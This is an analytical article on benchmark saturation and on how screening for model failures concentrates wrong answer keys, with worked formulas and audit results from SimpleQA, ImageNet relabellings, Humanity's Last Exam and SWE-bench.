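*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA because models had saturated older question sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on it. Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions and improved the answer keys. It tests what a model can answer without tools such as web search.

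Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *SimpleQA Verified* that the benchmark's original builders chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and that later filtering for the verified version partly selected for questions that were also difficult for GPT-4o and two other newer models. By late 2026 the best model nevertheless answered 94% correctly. The table combines that figure with others from Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

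| Model | Correct | Failures in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in late 2026 | 94% | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 74% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 66% | 340 |
| xAI model of July 2026 | 48% | 520 |
| Anthropic model of February 2026 | 47% | 530 |

The last model failed almost nine times as many of the same questions as the first. The best model failed only 60, so if a remedy corrected 60% of those errors, the measured rate would have a standard error of 6.3 points, even if all 60 answer keys were right.

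Some failures are refusals to answer. When Epoch AI asked the bare questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A failure screen that removes only correct answers would keep these refusals, although they contain no false answer for an edit to replace. On 27 August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess, and refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1% across the models it tested again. This makes scores easier to compare, but it turns some refusals into wrong guesses, and a guess that a model makes only because it was told to is a poor substitute for a false belief.

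Search reduces the supply in another way. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a suite of factuality tests from Google, includes one set of questions for models without search and another for models with it. The 2,104 questions in the first set reflect what users want to know, have answers in Wikipedia, and proved difficult for a group of open-source models (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% on the first set and 55% on the second. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on both, with 78.9% on the first and 85.6% on the second, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The two sets contain different questions, so the gap between them does not measure how much search helps. But collecting 1,000 failures from Gemini 3.1 Pro would take about 4,700 questions like those in the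 first set, or 6,900 like those in the second.

### What the study of saturation found

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how often benchmarks stop separating the best models. They collected 60 text benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports and widely cited papers, and compared the highest score on each, *s*₁, with the fifth highest, *s*₅. They divided the gap by an estimate of its standard error to get a ratio *R*, and defined a saturation index:

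*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *n* is the number of test questions. The index is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The ordinary formula divides by *n*, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. A test of 1,000 questions with a top score of 94% and a fifth-highest score of 90% has an index of 0.71, which counts as high. With the ordinary formula, its index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary formula, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them remained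 in the same category.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the statistical model. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this simple trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

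Saturation in this sense differs from a shortage of errors. If the five best models all scored 40% on a test, the index would be 1, yet each model would fail 600 of every 1,000 questions. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but their index cannot distinguish it from a test that models have mastered. Conversely, if the top score on a 1,000-question test is 94% and the fifth is 80%, the index is only 0.06, so the test still ranks models well even though the best one makes just 60 errors. The study therefore shows that many benchmarks have trouble ranking the leading models, but not how many have few errors left to collect.

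### Where errors are still plentiful

Models still make many mistakes in some areas, including specialist knowledge. *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks about subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. At its launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models gave correct answers only slightly more often than incorrect ones. The highest accuracy was 57% in spring 2026, and by September Artificial Analysis listed 67%. In October the company removed questions that had become saturated, which lowered most models' scores. The best accuracy on the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 68%, so collecting 1,000 failures from the most accurate model would take only about 3,100 questions.

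Models fail even more often on long professional tasks. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, an AI agent has to search a client's records, notice issues the client may have missed and prepare the work. Surge AI reports that the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. But an attempt must score at least 95% on the rubric to pass, so some failures may be nearly complete work with a minor omission. Finding and confirming an error in this work takes someone who knows tax law, whereas a name or a date can be looked up in a minute.

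The shortage is therefore mainly of ordinary questions that models get wrong and whose answers are easy to check. Knowledge editing tests have mostly used such questions, and they are not yet scarce for the small models in those tests. They are scarce for the best models, whose mistakes are increasingly on questions that need an expert to write the answer key.

New benchmarks start with plenty of errors because their builders choose material that is hard for current models, but the supply may not last long. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, or 279 failures. Within about a year, the best model on Epoch AI's list had 60 failures, although the two organisations did not necessarily use the same prompt. Errors disappeared faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026,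 scores 27% on the current version. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the model of that name, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100%.

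## Why wrong answer keys gather among the questions models fail

The pool sizes calculated so far do not account for wrong answer keys, which do not become rarer as models improve. When a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, nine in ten of its real mistakes disappear, but the wrong keys all remain in the pool, and the model will still disagree with many of them. Wrong keys therefore make up a growing share of the apparent failures, even if the builder is as careful as ever.

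### How a small share of wrong keys becomes a large one

Let *π* be the wrong-key share of the pool, *f* the fraction of all questions that survive the failure screen, and *c* the fraction of wrong-key questions that survive it. A pool of *N* questions then has *fN* survivors, and *πcN* of them have wrong keys. Dividing *πcN* by *fN* gives *θ*, the wrong-key share among the survivors:

*θ* = *πc* / *f*

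Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses this formula to study image benchmarks. To see what it implies for better models, write *a* for the model's accuracy on sound questions, meaning those with a clear statement and a correct key. The survivors are the wrong-key questions that the model fails plus the sound ones that it fails, so

*f* = *πc* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *a*)

In a pool of 10,000 questions where 2% of the keys are wrong, 200 questions have wrong keys and 9,800 are sound. This example assumes that the model never agrees with a wrong key, so *c* = 1.

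| Accuracy on sound questions | Valid failures | Wrong keys among survivors | *θ* | Survivors to check per valid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 200 | 4% | 1.04 |
| 90% | 980 | 200 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 98% | 196 | 200 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 99.8% | about 20 | 200 | 91% | 11 |

The last column is 1/(1 − *θ*). Wrong keys become the majority of the questions a model fails roughly when its error rate on sound questions falls below the share of wrong keys in the pool. A pool with 2% wrong keys is clean enough for a model that fails half the sound questions, but without checking it is nearly useless for a model that fails two in a thousand.

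This checking adds to the work of collecting a larger pool. To get 1,000 valid failures from the 90% model, a builder has to check about 1,200 apparent failures. For the 99.8% model, the builder has to check about 11,200 and discard about 10,200 of them.

A builder who looks only at the overall score can easily miss this. The 99.8% model scores 97.8% on the pool because it loses two points to wrong keys, and even a perfect model would score only 98%. The builder's mistakes account for almost all of the gap to 100%, though it looks like room for the model to improve. The best model on SimpleQA Verified failed 60 of 1,000 questions. If 2% of those 1,000 keys were wrong and the model disagreed with them all, 20 of the 60 failures would be false.

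### When a model agrees with a wrong key

In the worst case *c* is 1, but it can be lower because the screen misses wrong-key questions when the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the key for the chief-scientist question is still "Sutskever", a model trained on text from 2023 will answer "Sutskever" too, and the scoring program will mark it correct. The same happens when the builder believes a popular misconception that also appears in the training text. A model may also have memorised the test, including its wrong keys, if the questions and answers leaked into its training text. On a multiple-choice question, a guess can also match the wrong key.

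If the model in the example failed only half of the wrong-key questions, the four values of *θ* would be 2%, 9%, 34% and 84%. The same problem would then appear after roughly one more halving of the error rate. The wrong keys to questions the model passes also do harm, because the model gets credit for wrong answers and anyone who reviews only its failures will miss these keys.

A screen raises the wrong-key share whenever *c* is larger than *f*, and this can happen when *c* is quite low. The relation is easiest to see in odds:

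*θ* / (1 − *θ*) = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × [*c* / (1 − *a*)]

The last factor is how many times more often a wrong-key question survives than a sound one. If wrong-key questions survive ten times as often, the odds that a survivor has a wrong key are ten times the odds in the pool.

### Early reviews of ImageNet mistakes

The best measurements of *c* and *θ* come from image recognition, where researchers have argued over wrong keys for years. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each with one label from 1,000 categories. The label is the answer key, and a classifier is marked correct if its top choice matches. Many photographs show several objects, and the label often reflects the search query that retrieved the picture more than its most prominent object.

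In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human annotations, known as ReaL, to test whether the field had begun to overfit to the quirks of ImageNet's labelling. They found that recent classifiers had improved much less on the new labels than on the original ones, so some of the apparent progress seems to have come from learning those quirks. A classifier that learns them will agree with more of the wrong labels, which lowers *c*.

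In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake a large Google classifier made on 20,000 of the photographs. Earlier researchers had already recorded more than one acceptable label for these photographs where needed. The classifier scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes. After a panel of five reviewed them, 298 (44%) no longer counted as clear mistakes because the answer was acceptable, the case was unclear, or the label was faulty. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the classifier called "bagel". A second, stronger classifier made 198 predictions that were new to the panel, and 92 of those also turned out to be acceptable or to involve problematic labels.

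The reviews took a lot of work. In one photograph, the classifier had reported a taxi where the reviewers saw only a yellow car. They identified a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, searched for pictures of taxis there, and found the same car model and style of licence plate, confirming that the classifier was right. Each of the five reviewers judged all 221 answers that no earlier model had given, and the group then discussed every case on which they disagreed. In several of these discussions, one reviewer had noticed evidence that the other four had missed.

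Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-M, a test of 68 images, from the 676 apparent mistakes. They kept only errors that a person would find obvious and that at least three of four good classifiers made, so they excluded some images for reasons other than wrong labels. They acknowledged that if every classifier agrees with a wrong label, the image never appears as a mistake and nobody reviews it.

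Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, had instead concluded that label errors had only a minor influence on the group of images that nearly all models miss. They found that 46.0% of the validation images were "trivial", meaning that at least ten of eleven very different classifiers got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that at least ten got them wrong. Many of the impossible images showed several objects or an unusual view.

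That conclusion was probably too mild. Their list of label errors came from an automatic search that crowd workers then checked, and it covered only about 6% of the images. In a later experiment, they drew 100 images from each of three difficulty groups, removed those on the list, and cut the groups to 57 images each. One group must have lost 43 images in the removal step. They do not say which, but it was most likely the impossible images. Guo later used better labels to check images from a screen that selected a similar share of the validation set, and found that 41% were mislabeled.

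### Guo's measurement on relabelled images

To measure *θ* directly, a researcher needs a pool in which someone has checked every key, including the keys to questions that models get right. ImageNet now has two such checks, ReaL and ReImageNet. The second comes from Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven annotators worked through the validation set in groups of related categories, rewrote definitions that did not fit the photographs, and drew a box around each object that stands out on first viewing. They had suggestions from object detectors and other models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category.

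Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images and applied hundreds of failure screens. Some required one classifier to fail, some required many, and some gave each classifier several randomly cropped views and required it to fail on all of them. For every screen, Guo counted how many of the images it kept had a wrong label. Guo treated a label as wrong if ReImageNet's annotators had not drawn a box around any object of that category or an equivalent one. By this definition, 11.1% of the whole set had wrong labels, excluding the 2% of images on which the annotators were unsure.

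There were 1,892 images, 3.8% of the set, that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. These classifiers had been trained on ImageNet's own labels. Of the 1,833 of these images with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could have named a different object in the picture. Only 11%, or 204 images, were the kind a benchmark builder wants, with a correct label, a single labelled object, and no classifier that named anything actually in the picture.

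Retrying protects against chance failures, but it did not help here because classifiers fail on a mislabeled image as consistently as on a very hard one. On eight new random views of each surviving image, the 66 classifiers gave the original label only 0.7% of the time.

By these figures, about 1,120 of the roughly 5,400 wrong labels survived the screen, so *c* was only about 0.21. One reason is that an image was removed if even one of the 66 classifiers happened to agree with its wrong label. But only about 1.6% of the correctly labelled images survived, so wrong labels were nearly 13 times as likely to get through. In the odds formula, that factor raises the wrong-label share from 11.1% to 61%.

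The pattern also holds for individual classifiers. AlexNet, an early network, gets 56.5% of the validation images right, and 18% of its mistakes are on images with wrong labels. The most accurate classifier in the group gets 88.4% right, and 42% of its mistakes are on such images. *c* fell from about 0.7 for AlexNet to a little over 0.4 for the better classifier, which agreed with more of the wrong labels. Real mistakes fell faster, so wrong labels accounted for a larger share of the remaining mistakes. Volkov and colleagues report a similar result. Correcting the labels raised the scores of general multimodal models such as GPT-5.4 by 5 to 6 points, but raised the score of the strongest classifier trained on ImageNet's labels by only 0.05.

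Any single figure for the wrong-label share is uncertain, because the two relabellings often disagree. Under ReaL, the share is 15.7% of all images and 69% of the all-66 survivors. The relabellings agree on 86% of images, but mostly that the label is correct. At least one of them marks the label wrong on 9,858 images, and both do so on only 3,008 of these. Trained annotators also make mistakes. On a set of difficult images, Volkov and colleagues' annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases where it differed from theirs. Still, the wrong-label share rises by a large amount under either relabelling, which matters more here than its exact level.

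Guo's paper is a single-author preprint from Meta, dated November 2026, and its code and per-image data had not been released by then. Language-model agents designed, wrote and ran the experiments under Guo's direction. Other researchers could repeat the central count without the code, since the classifiers and ReaL are public and ReImageNet is available on request for research. Until someone does, the figures rest on one analysis.

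### How fast the share grows

Across its many screens, the study found that *θ* depended mainly on how many images survived and much less on how the screen had removed the rest. Guo fitted a power law to the relation,

log *c* = *α* + *β* log *f*

where *α* and *β* are constants for each type of screen. Putting this into *θ* = *πc*/*f* makes *θ* proportional to *f* raised to the power *β* − 1, so each time the number of survivors halves, the wrong-label share grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power 1 − *β*. When the screen becomes stricter by adding classifiers, *β* is 0.58 and the factor is 1.34. When it becomes stricter by adding views for one classifier, *β* is 0.43 and the factor is 1.49. In other words, adding classifiers until half of the survivors are gone removes only about a third of the wrong labels.

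The mildest screen keeps whatever one ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets wrong. It lets through about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. Cutting that set down to the size left by the strictest screen, the all-66 screen, takes a little over two and a half halvings. Multiplying 28% by 1.34 for each halving gives about 61%, which is what Guo measured.

If *c* stayed at 1, the factor would be 2, so the worked example with *c* = 1 is too pessimistic for ImageNet. Guo tested that assumption as a baseline, and its predictions for new classifiers were off by about 30 points or more.

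The fitted curve did far better. Guo held back two families of classifiers and chose the screens and prediction rules in advance. The mean error was 2.4 percentage points both for 213 screens built from 22 models that match images with text and for 181 screens built from 14 models pretrained on very large image collections. These models differ a good deal from the original 66, but they were tested on the same 50,000 photographs, so the test shows that the curve holds for new screening models but not whether it holds for new questions.

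### Where the curve fails

Guo also applied the screening rules of published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images, then tested the curve on other image sets. The labels for ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newly collected photographs that imitates the original validation set, came from a separate human relabelling. The figures are the percentages of images left after screening that have wrong labels.

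| Screen | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule (four models fail) | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule (one model fails on 324 crops) | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet-A's rule (200 categories allowed) | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 fails | 27.1 | 26.5 |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 42.8 | 33.5 |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 66.7 | 45.7 |

On ImageNet-V2, the prediction is good for the mild screen and much too low for the strict ones. Guo also had two language models that can read images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge a sample of the labels. After correction for the models' known error rates, the estimated share of wrong labels for the strictest screen was 53%, compared with a matching prediction of 58%. The size and direction of the prediction's error therefore depend on who decides which labels are wrong. Under either standard, more than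 half of the images left after the strictest screen have wrong labels.

CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, is the closest real case to the worked example because its labels are very clean and the best classifiers rarely fail. About 50 people voted on each test image, and the most common vote differs from the label for only 0.8% of images. The strictest screens built from the strongest classifiers let through between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels (7 of 13 in one screen). The curve predicted fewer wrong labels in these screens, and its mean error across all CIFAR-10 screens was 10.1 points.

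Guo's explanation fits the formula. A typical single classifier fails about half of the wrongly labelled images in both datasets, 47% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet, so *c* is similar. But the CIFAR-10 classifiers fail far fewer of the correctly labelled images. A curve fitted on ImageNet, where even good classifiers confuse similar dog breeds, underestimates how far *θ* can rise once a model gets nearly all the sound questions right. That makes the curve risky to rely on when building tests for strong models.

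With ImageNet-A's rule, the number of survivors is misleading in the opposite direction. ImageNet-A limited the classifier to 200 of the 1,000 categories. In Guo's replay, the rule kept 2.3% of the images with 200 categories and 6.9% with all 1,000, so the restriction made the screen look three times as strict. The wrong-label share was similar, at 24% and 28%. With fewer categories, a classifier has fewer ways to disagree with a label, whether right or wrong, so *c* and *f* fall by about the same factor and their ratio stays about the same. The number of survivors therefore predicts the wrong-key share only if the screen becomes stricter by requiring more failures, not by making the questions easier.

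One of Guo's tests, closer to ordinary question answering, used VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. The official answer is the most common of the ten, and Guo called it disputed if fewer than five people had given it. Official answers were disputed for 19% of all questions and 66% of those that six vision-language models all failed. The ImageNet curve predicted such shares with a mean error of 1.6 points, which is surprisingly good for a different task. But disagreement among people does not prove that the official answer is wrong, and the mean error rose to 7.9 points under VQA's own, more generous scoring rule.

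### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

The replays show what a screening rule does to ImageNet's validation images. The published benchmarks contain different images, and some benchmarks were also cleaned by hand, so Guo audited two of them directly.

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) collects images that CLIP ViT-L/14, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched most of those to their originals. Of the 5,464 with a settled annotation, 32% have no correct answer among the labels the benchmark accepts. The builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining images still had wrong labels.

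Corrected labels change the ranking of models very little. When Guo accepted only categories that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places, and the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The rise was small because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The model gained credit on 26% of the images it had failed, but lost credit on 13% of those it had passed because it had named something that was not in the picture.

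Wrong answer keys do much more harm to an error-correction test, because such a test uses only the questions the model failed. On the ImageNet half, 51% of the best model's errors are on images without a correct accepted answer. If someone tested a remedy on all of that model's errors on this half, then in about half the cases the remedy could succeed only by making the model give a wrong answer.

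In ImageNet-A, by contrast, Guo reports no measurable enrichment of wrong labels. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) collected pictures from the web and deleted any that ResNet-50 classifiers got right or for which they gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 pictures to 8,925. Human annotators then picked out clear images of a single object. One volunteer labelled 200 of the published images for Guo without seeing any model's answers, could decide on 140, and found 10% of those wrongly labelled. That is no higher than the 11.1% in ImageNet as a whole.

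The volunteer could not decide on 60 of the images, and if all of those labels were wrong, the share would be 37%. Volkov and colleagues had also checked labels against the answers of two dissimilar models, using only images on which the models agreed. The models' shared answer differed from the label for 14.8% of such images in ImageNet-A, but was wrong for only 2.57% of comparable ImageNet images. From the difference, they estimated that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels, or 5.8%, are wrong. This assumes that the two models make shared mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs, which is doubtful because the builders chose ImageNet-A's images because a classifier had misclassified them. In any case, a lower bound of 5.8% is compatible with Guo's 10%.

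Nobody has measured what share of the web pictures had wrong labels before screening, so ImageNet-A is not evidence that its screen collected no errors. More likely, the screen did collect errors and the annotators later removed many of them. AdVQA, a set of picture questions that people wrote to fool a model, gives this explanation some support. Its builders kept a question only if at least two people judged it valid, and Guo, who had expected more disputed answers there than in VQA v2, found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%).

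### What it takes to verify the survivors

A strict failure screen does nearly the same job as a label-error detector, a program that finds wrong labels by looking for images where the models' predictions conflict with the label. Guo ranked the validation images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the label, then took the lowest-ranked images, as many as the all-66 screen had kept. In this set, 58% of the images had wrong labels, compared with 61% in the screen's set, and the two sets shared 77% of their images. A benchmark builder who skips verification therefore publishes as a test much the same list that people who clean datasets would send to annotators for correction.

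A few hard questions remain after the cleaning. Guo kept only the remaining images in which the labelled object was the only one, according to both ReImageNet and ReaL, and then tested the 36 classifiers that had not been used in the screen.

| Classifiers that must fail | Survivors | Wrong labels | Verified | Survivors per verified image | New classifiers' accuracy on verified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
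| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38% | 694 | 11 | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42% | 444 | 13 | 44% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61% | 41 | 46 | 25% |

The same 36 classifiers average 79% on the full validation set, so the verified images are still much harder than ordinary ones. On all 5,735 images left after the middle screen, the classifiers had scored only 22%, but 48% of their errors were on images with wrong labels, which made the set seem harder than it was. Guo got a similar result on ImageNet-V2, where 265 of the 2,061 remaining images passed the check and accuracy rose from 23% to 45%.

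Finding one valid failure can take far more survivors than 1/(1 − *θ*) suggests. With 61% wrong labels, that formula gives 2.6 survivors per valid failure, but Guo needed 46. The formula accounts only for discarding questions with wrong keys, whereas Guo also discarded pictures with several objects and every image on which the two relabellings disagreed. The second rule removed many images. ReImageNet's labels alone mark 204 of the all-66 survivors as truly hard images, but only 41 were left once ReaL had to confirm the label as well, even though this stricter check did not test whether a classifier had named something in the picture. The formula therefore gives a minimum, which applies only if a single check settles each case.

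Guo recommends that builders replay a new screen on a fully relabelled set and publish the share of surviving questions that have wrong keys. Because the curve failed on new pools, builders also need to check a sample of their own surviving questions by hand. Language models can help with that check but cannot yet replace people. Guo's two judges together found about two thirds of the wrong labels in one part of ImageNet-Hard, but only 1 of the 14 that the volunteer found in ImageNet-A.

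Image labels come from a fixed list, and a person can often check one by looking at the picture. Text and code benchmarks have neither advantage. The evidence on what share of their answer keys are wrong comes from audits of individual benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks).

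## What audits of hard text and coding benchmarks found

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark of the same name (HLE) for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, which include translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports (University of Sydney, 2026). HLE accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Expert reviewers then spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

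These rules made it easy for questions with wrong answer keys to pass the screen. If a contributor made a mistake in the key, the models' correct answers would be counted as errors.

### Three checks of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used its agent Crow and outside experts to check HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. Scale AI later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. A conflict with the literature is strong evidence that an answer is wrong, but published claims can also be wrong or out of date. Part of the difference between the two estimates may therefore come from how much evidence each group required to count an answer as wrong.

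In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) report finding wrong answer keys while preparing a study of how well models check each other's reasoning. They started with 228 physics questions and removed those that had images, did not require an exact answer or needed no multi-step reasoning. Of the 99 that remained, 16 (16%) had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the questions were not selected at random.

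They also dropped 11 questions while labelling solutions, some of which had no single right answer. Three described an alternative universe whose rules were too loose to determine the answer. Another, on metal fatigue, requires a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 HLE items. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the decision, accepting 668 items (27%) as sound. For items that looked repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired items (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are undecided.

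In one of the repaired items, a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects each word. The question is how often the larger model accepts if the two models are identical. The correct theoretical answer is "always", but the original answer key had "less than always" because computer hardware introduces tiny numerical differences.

The 46% includes items with problems other than a wrong key. Some needed only an improved worked solution, which does not affect scoring, and others had garbled notation. Zhai and colleagues' results on text-only questions allow a better estimate. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and "changed items" are those whose question or key the team revised.

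| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

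Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the faulty items. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the share of items they changed equals the overall gain divided by the gain on those items. That share is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the question or the answer key.

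After the repairs, every model did better on the changed items than on the set as a whole. GPT-5.2, for instance, got 52.5% of them right, compared with 43.3% overall. Selecting questions that models get wrong would produce this pattern, because it picks up fairly ordinary questions with wrong answer keys as well as difficult questions with correct ones. But models also helped with the repairs, which may have shifted some of the new keys towards the answers that models tend to give.

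Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, some of them in its Qwen team, so they were correcting a benchmark used to test their own company's models. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Qwen3-Max's gain was unremarkable and the order of the models hardly changed. The reporting has small inconsistencies, though. The table gives Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 identical scores on the original questions, while the text reports a slightly larger gain for Qwen3-Max than the table does.

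The problem is larger for an error-correction test than the overall gains suggest. If 26% of the items were changed, those items account for about 35% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on the original HLE and about 30% of Grok 4.1's. As on ImageNet, the share is higher for the stronger model.

### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that the developers of an open-source Python project have already fixed. The model sees a description of the problem and the old code, and writes a change. It passes if the changed code passes hidden tests from the developers' fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair, which became SWE-bench Verified.

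By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, whose own models compete on the benchmark, investigated whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every defect they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had defects that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or engineer.

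Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 have tests that require details of the original fix that a correct solution does not need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One of these tasks describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. The remaining seven tasks have various other faults.

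The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a lower bound because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those reliably, it must be possible to pass their tests, but the tests might accept incomplete work.

At most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%, are therefore sound. Models also passed some of the unsound tasks, so the top score of 80.9%, though close to that limit, doesn't show that the best model had solved nearly every sound one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added this parameter.

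OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's ID number. A model that remembers a fix can supply details that a strict test requires but the description leaves out, so its score can exceed the share of tasks that are sound.

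Memorised fixes also change the share of failures that come from defective tasks. A score of 80.9% means about 404 passes and 96 failures. If the best model solved none of the 82 defective tasks, they account for 85% of its failures. If it solved 31 of them, the other 51 account for 53%. In either case, a correction test built from these failures without checking them would contain more defective tasks than sound ones.

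### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark as well and then withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

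By these counts, only 66 to 73% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, well below the best pass rate of 80.3%. Part of the gap comes from tasks that count as broken because their tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

But a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests would score only 75 to 77%. The best model must therefore have passed at least another 4 to 5% of the tasks despite strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. It may have guessed the project's conventions or remembered the original fix, though OpenAI had found less memorisation on this benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified. Some tasks may also have been fairer than the reviewers thought.

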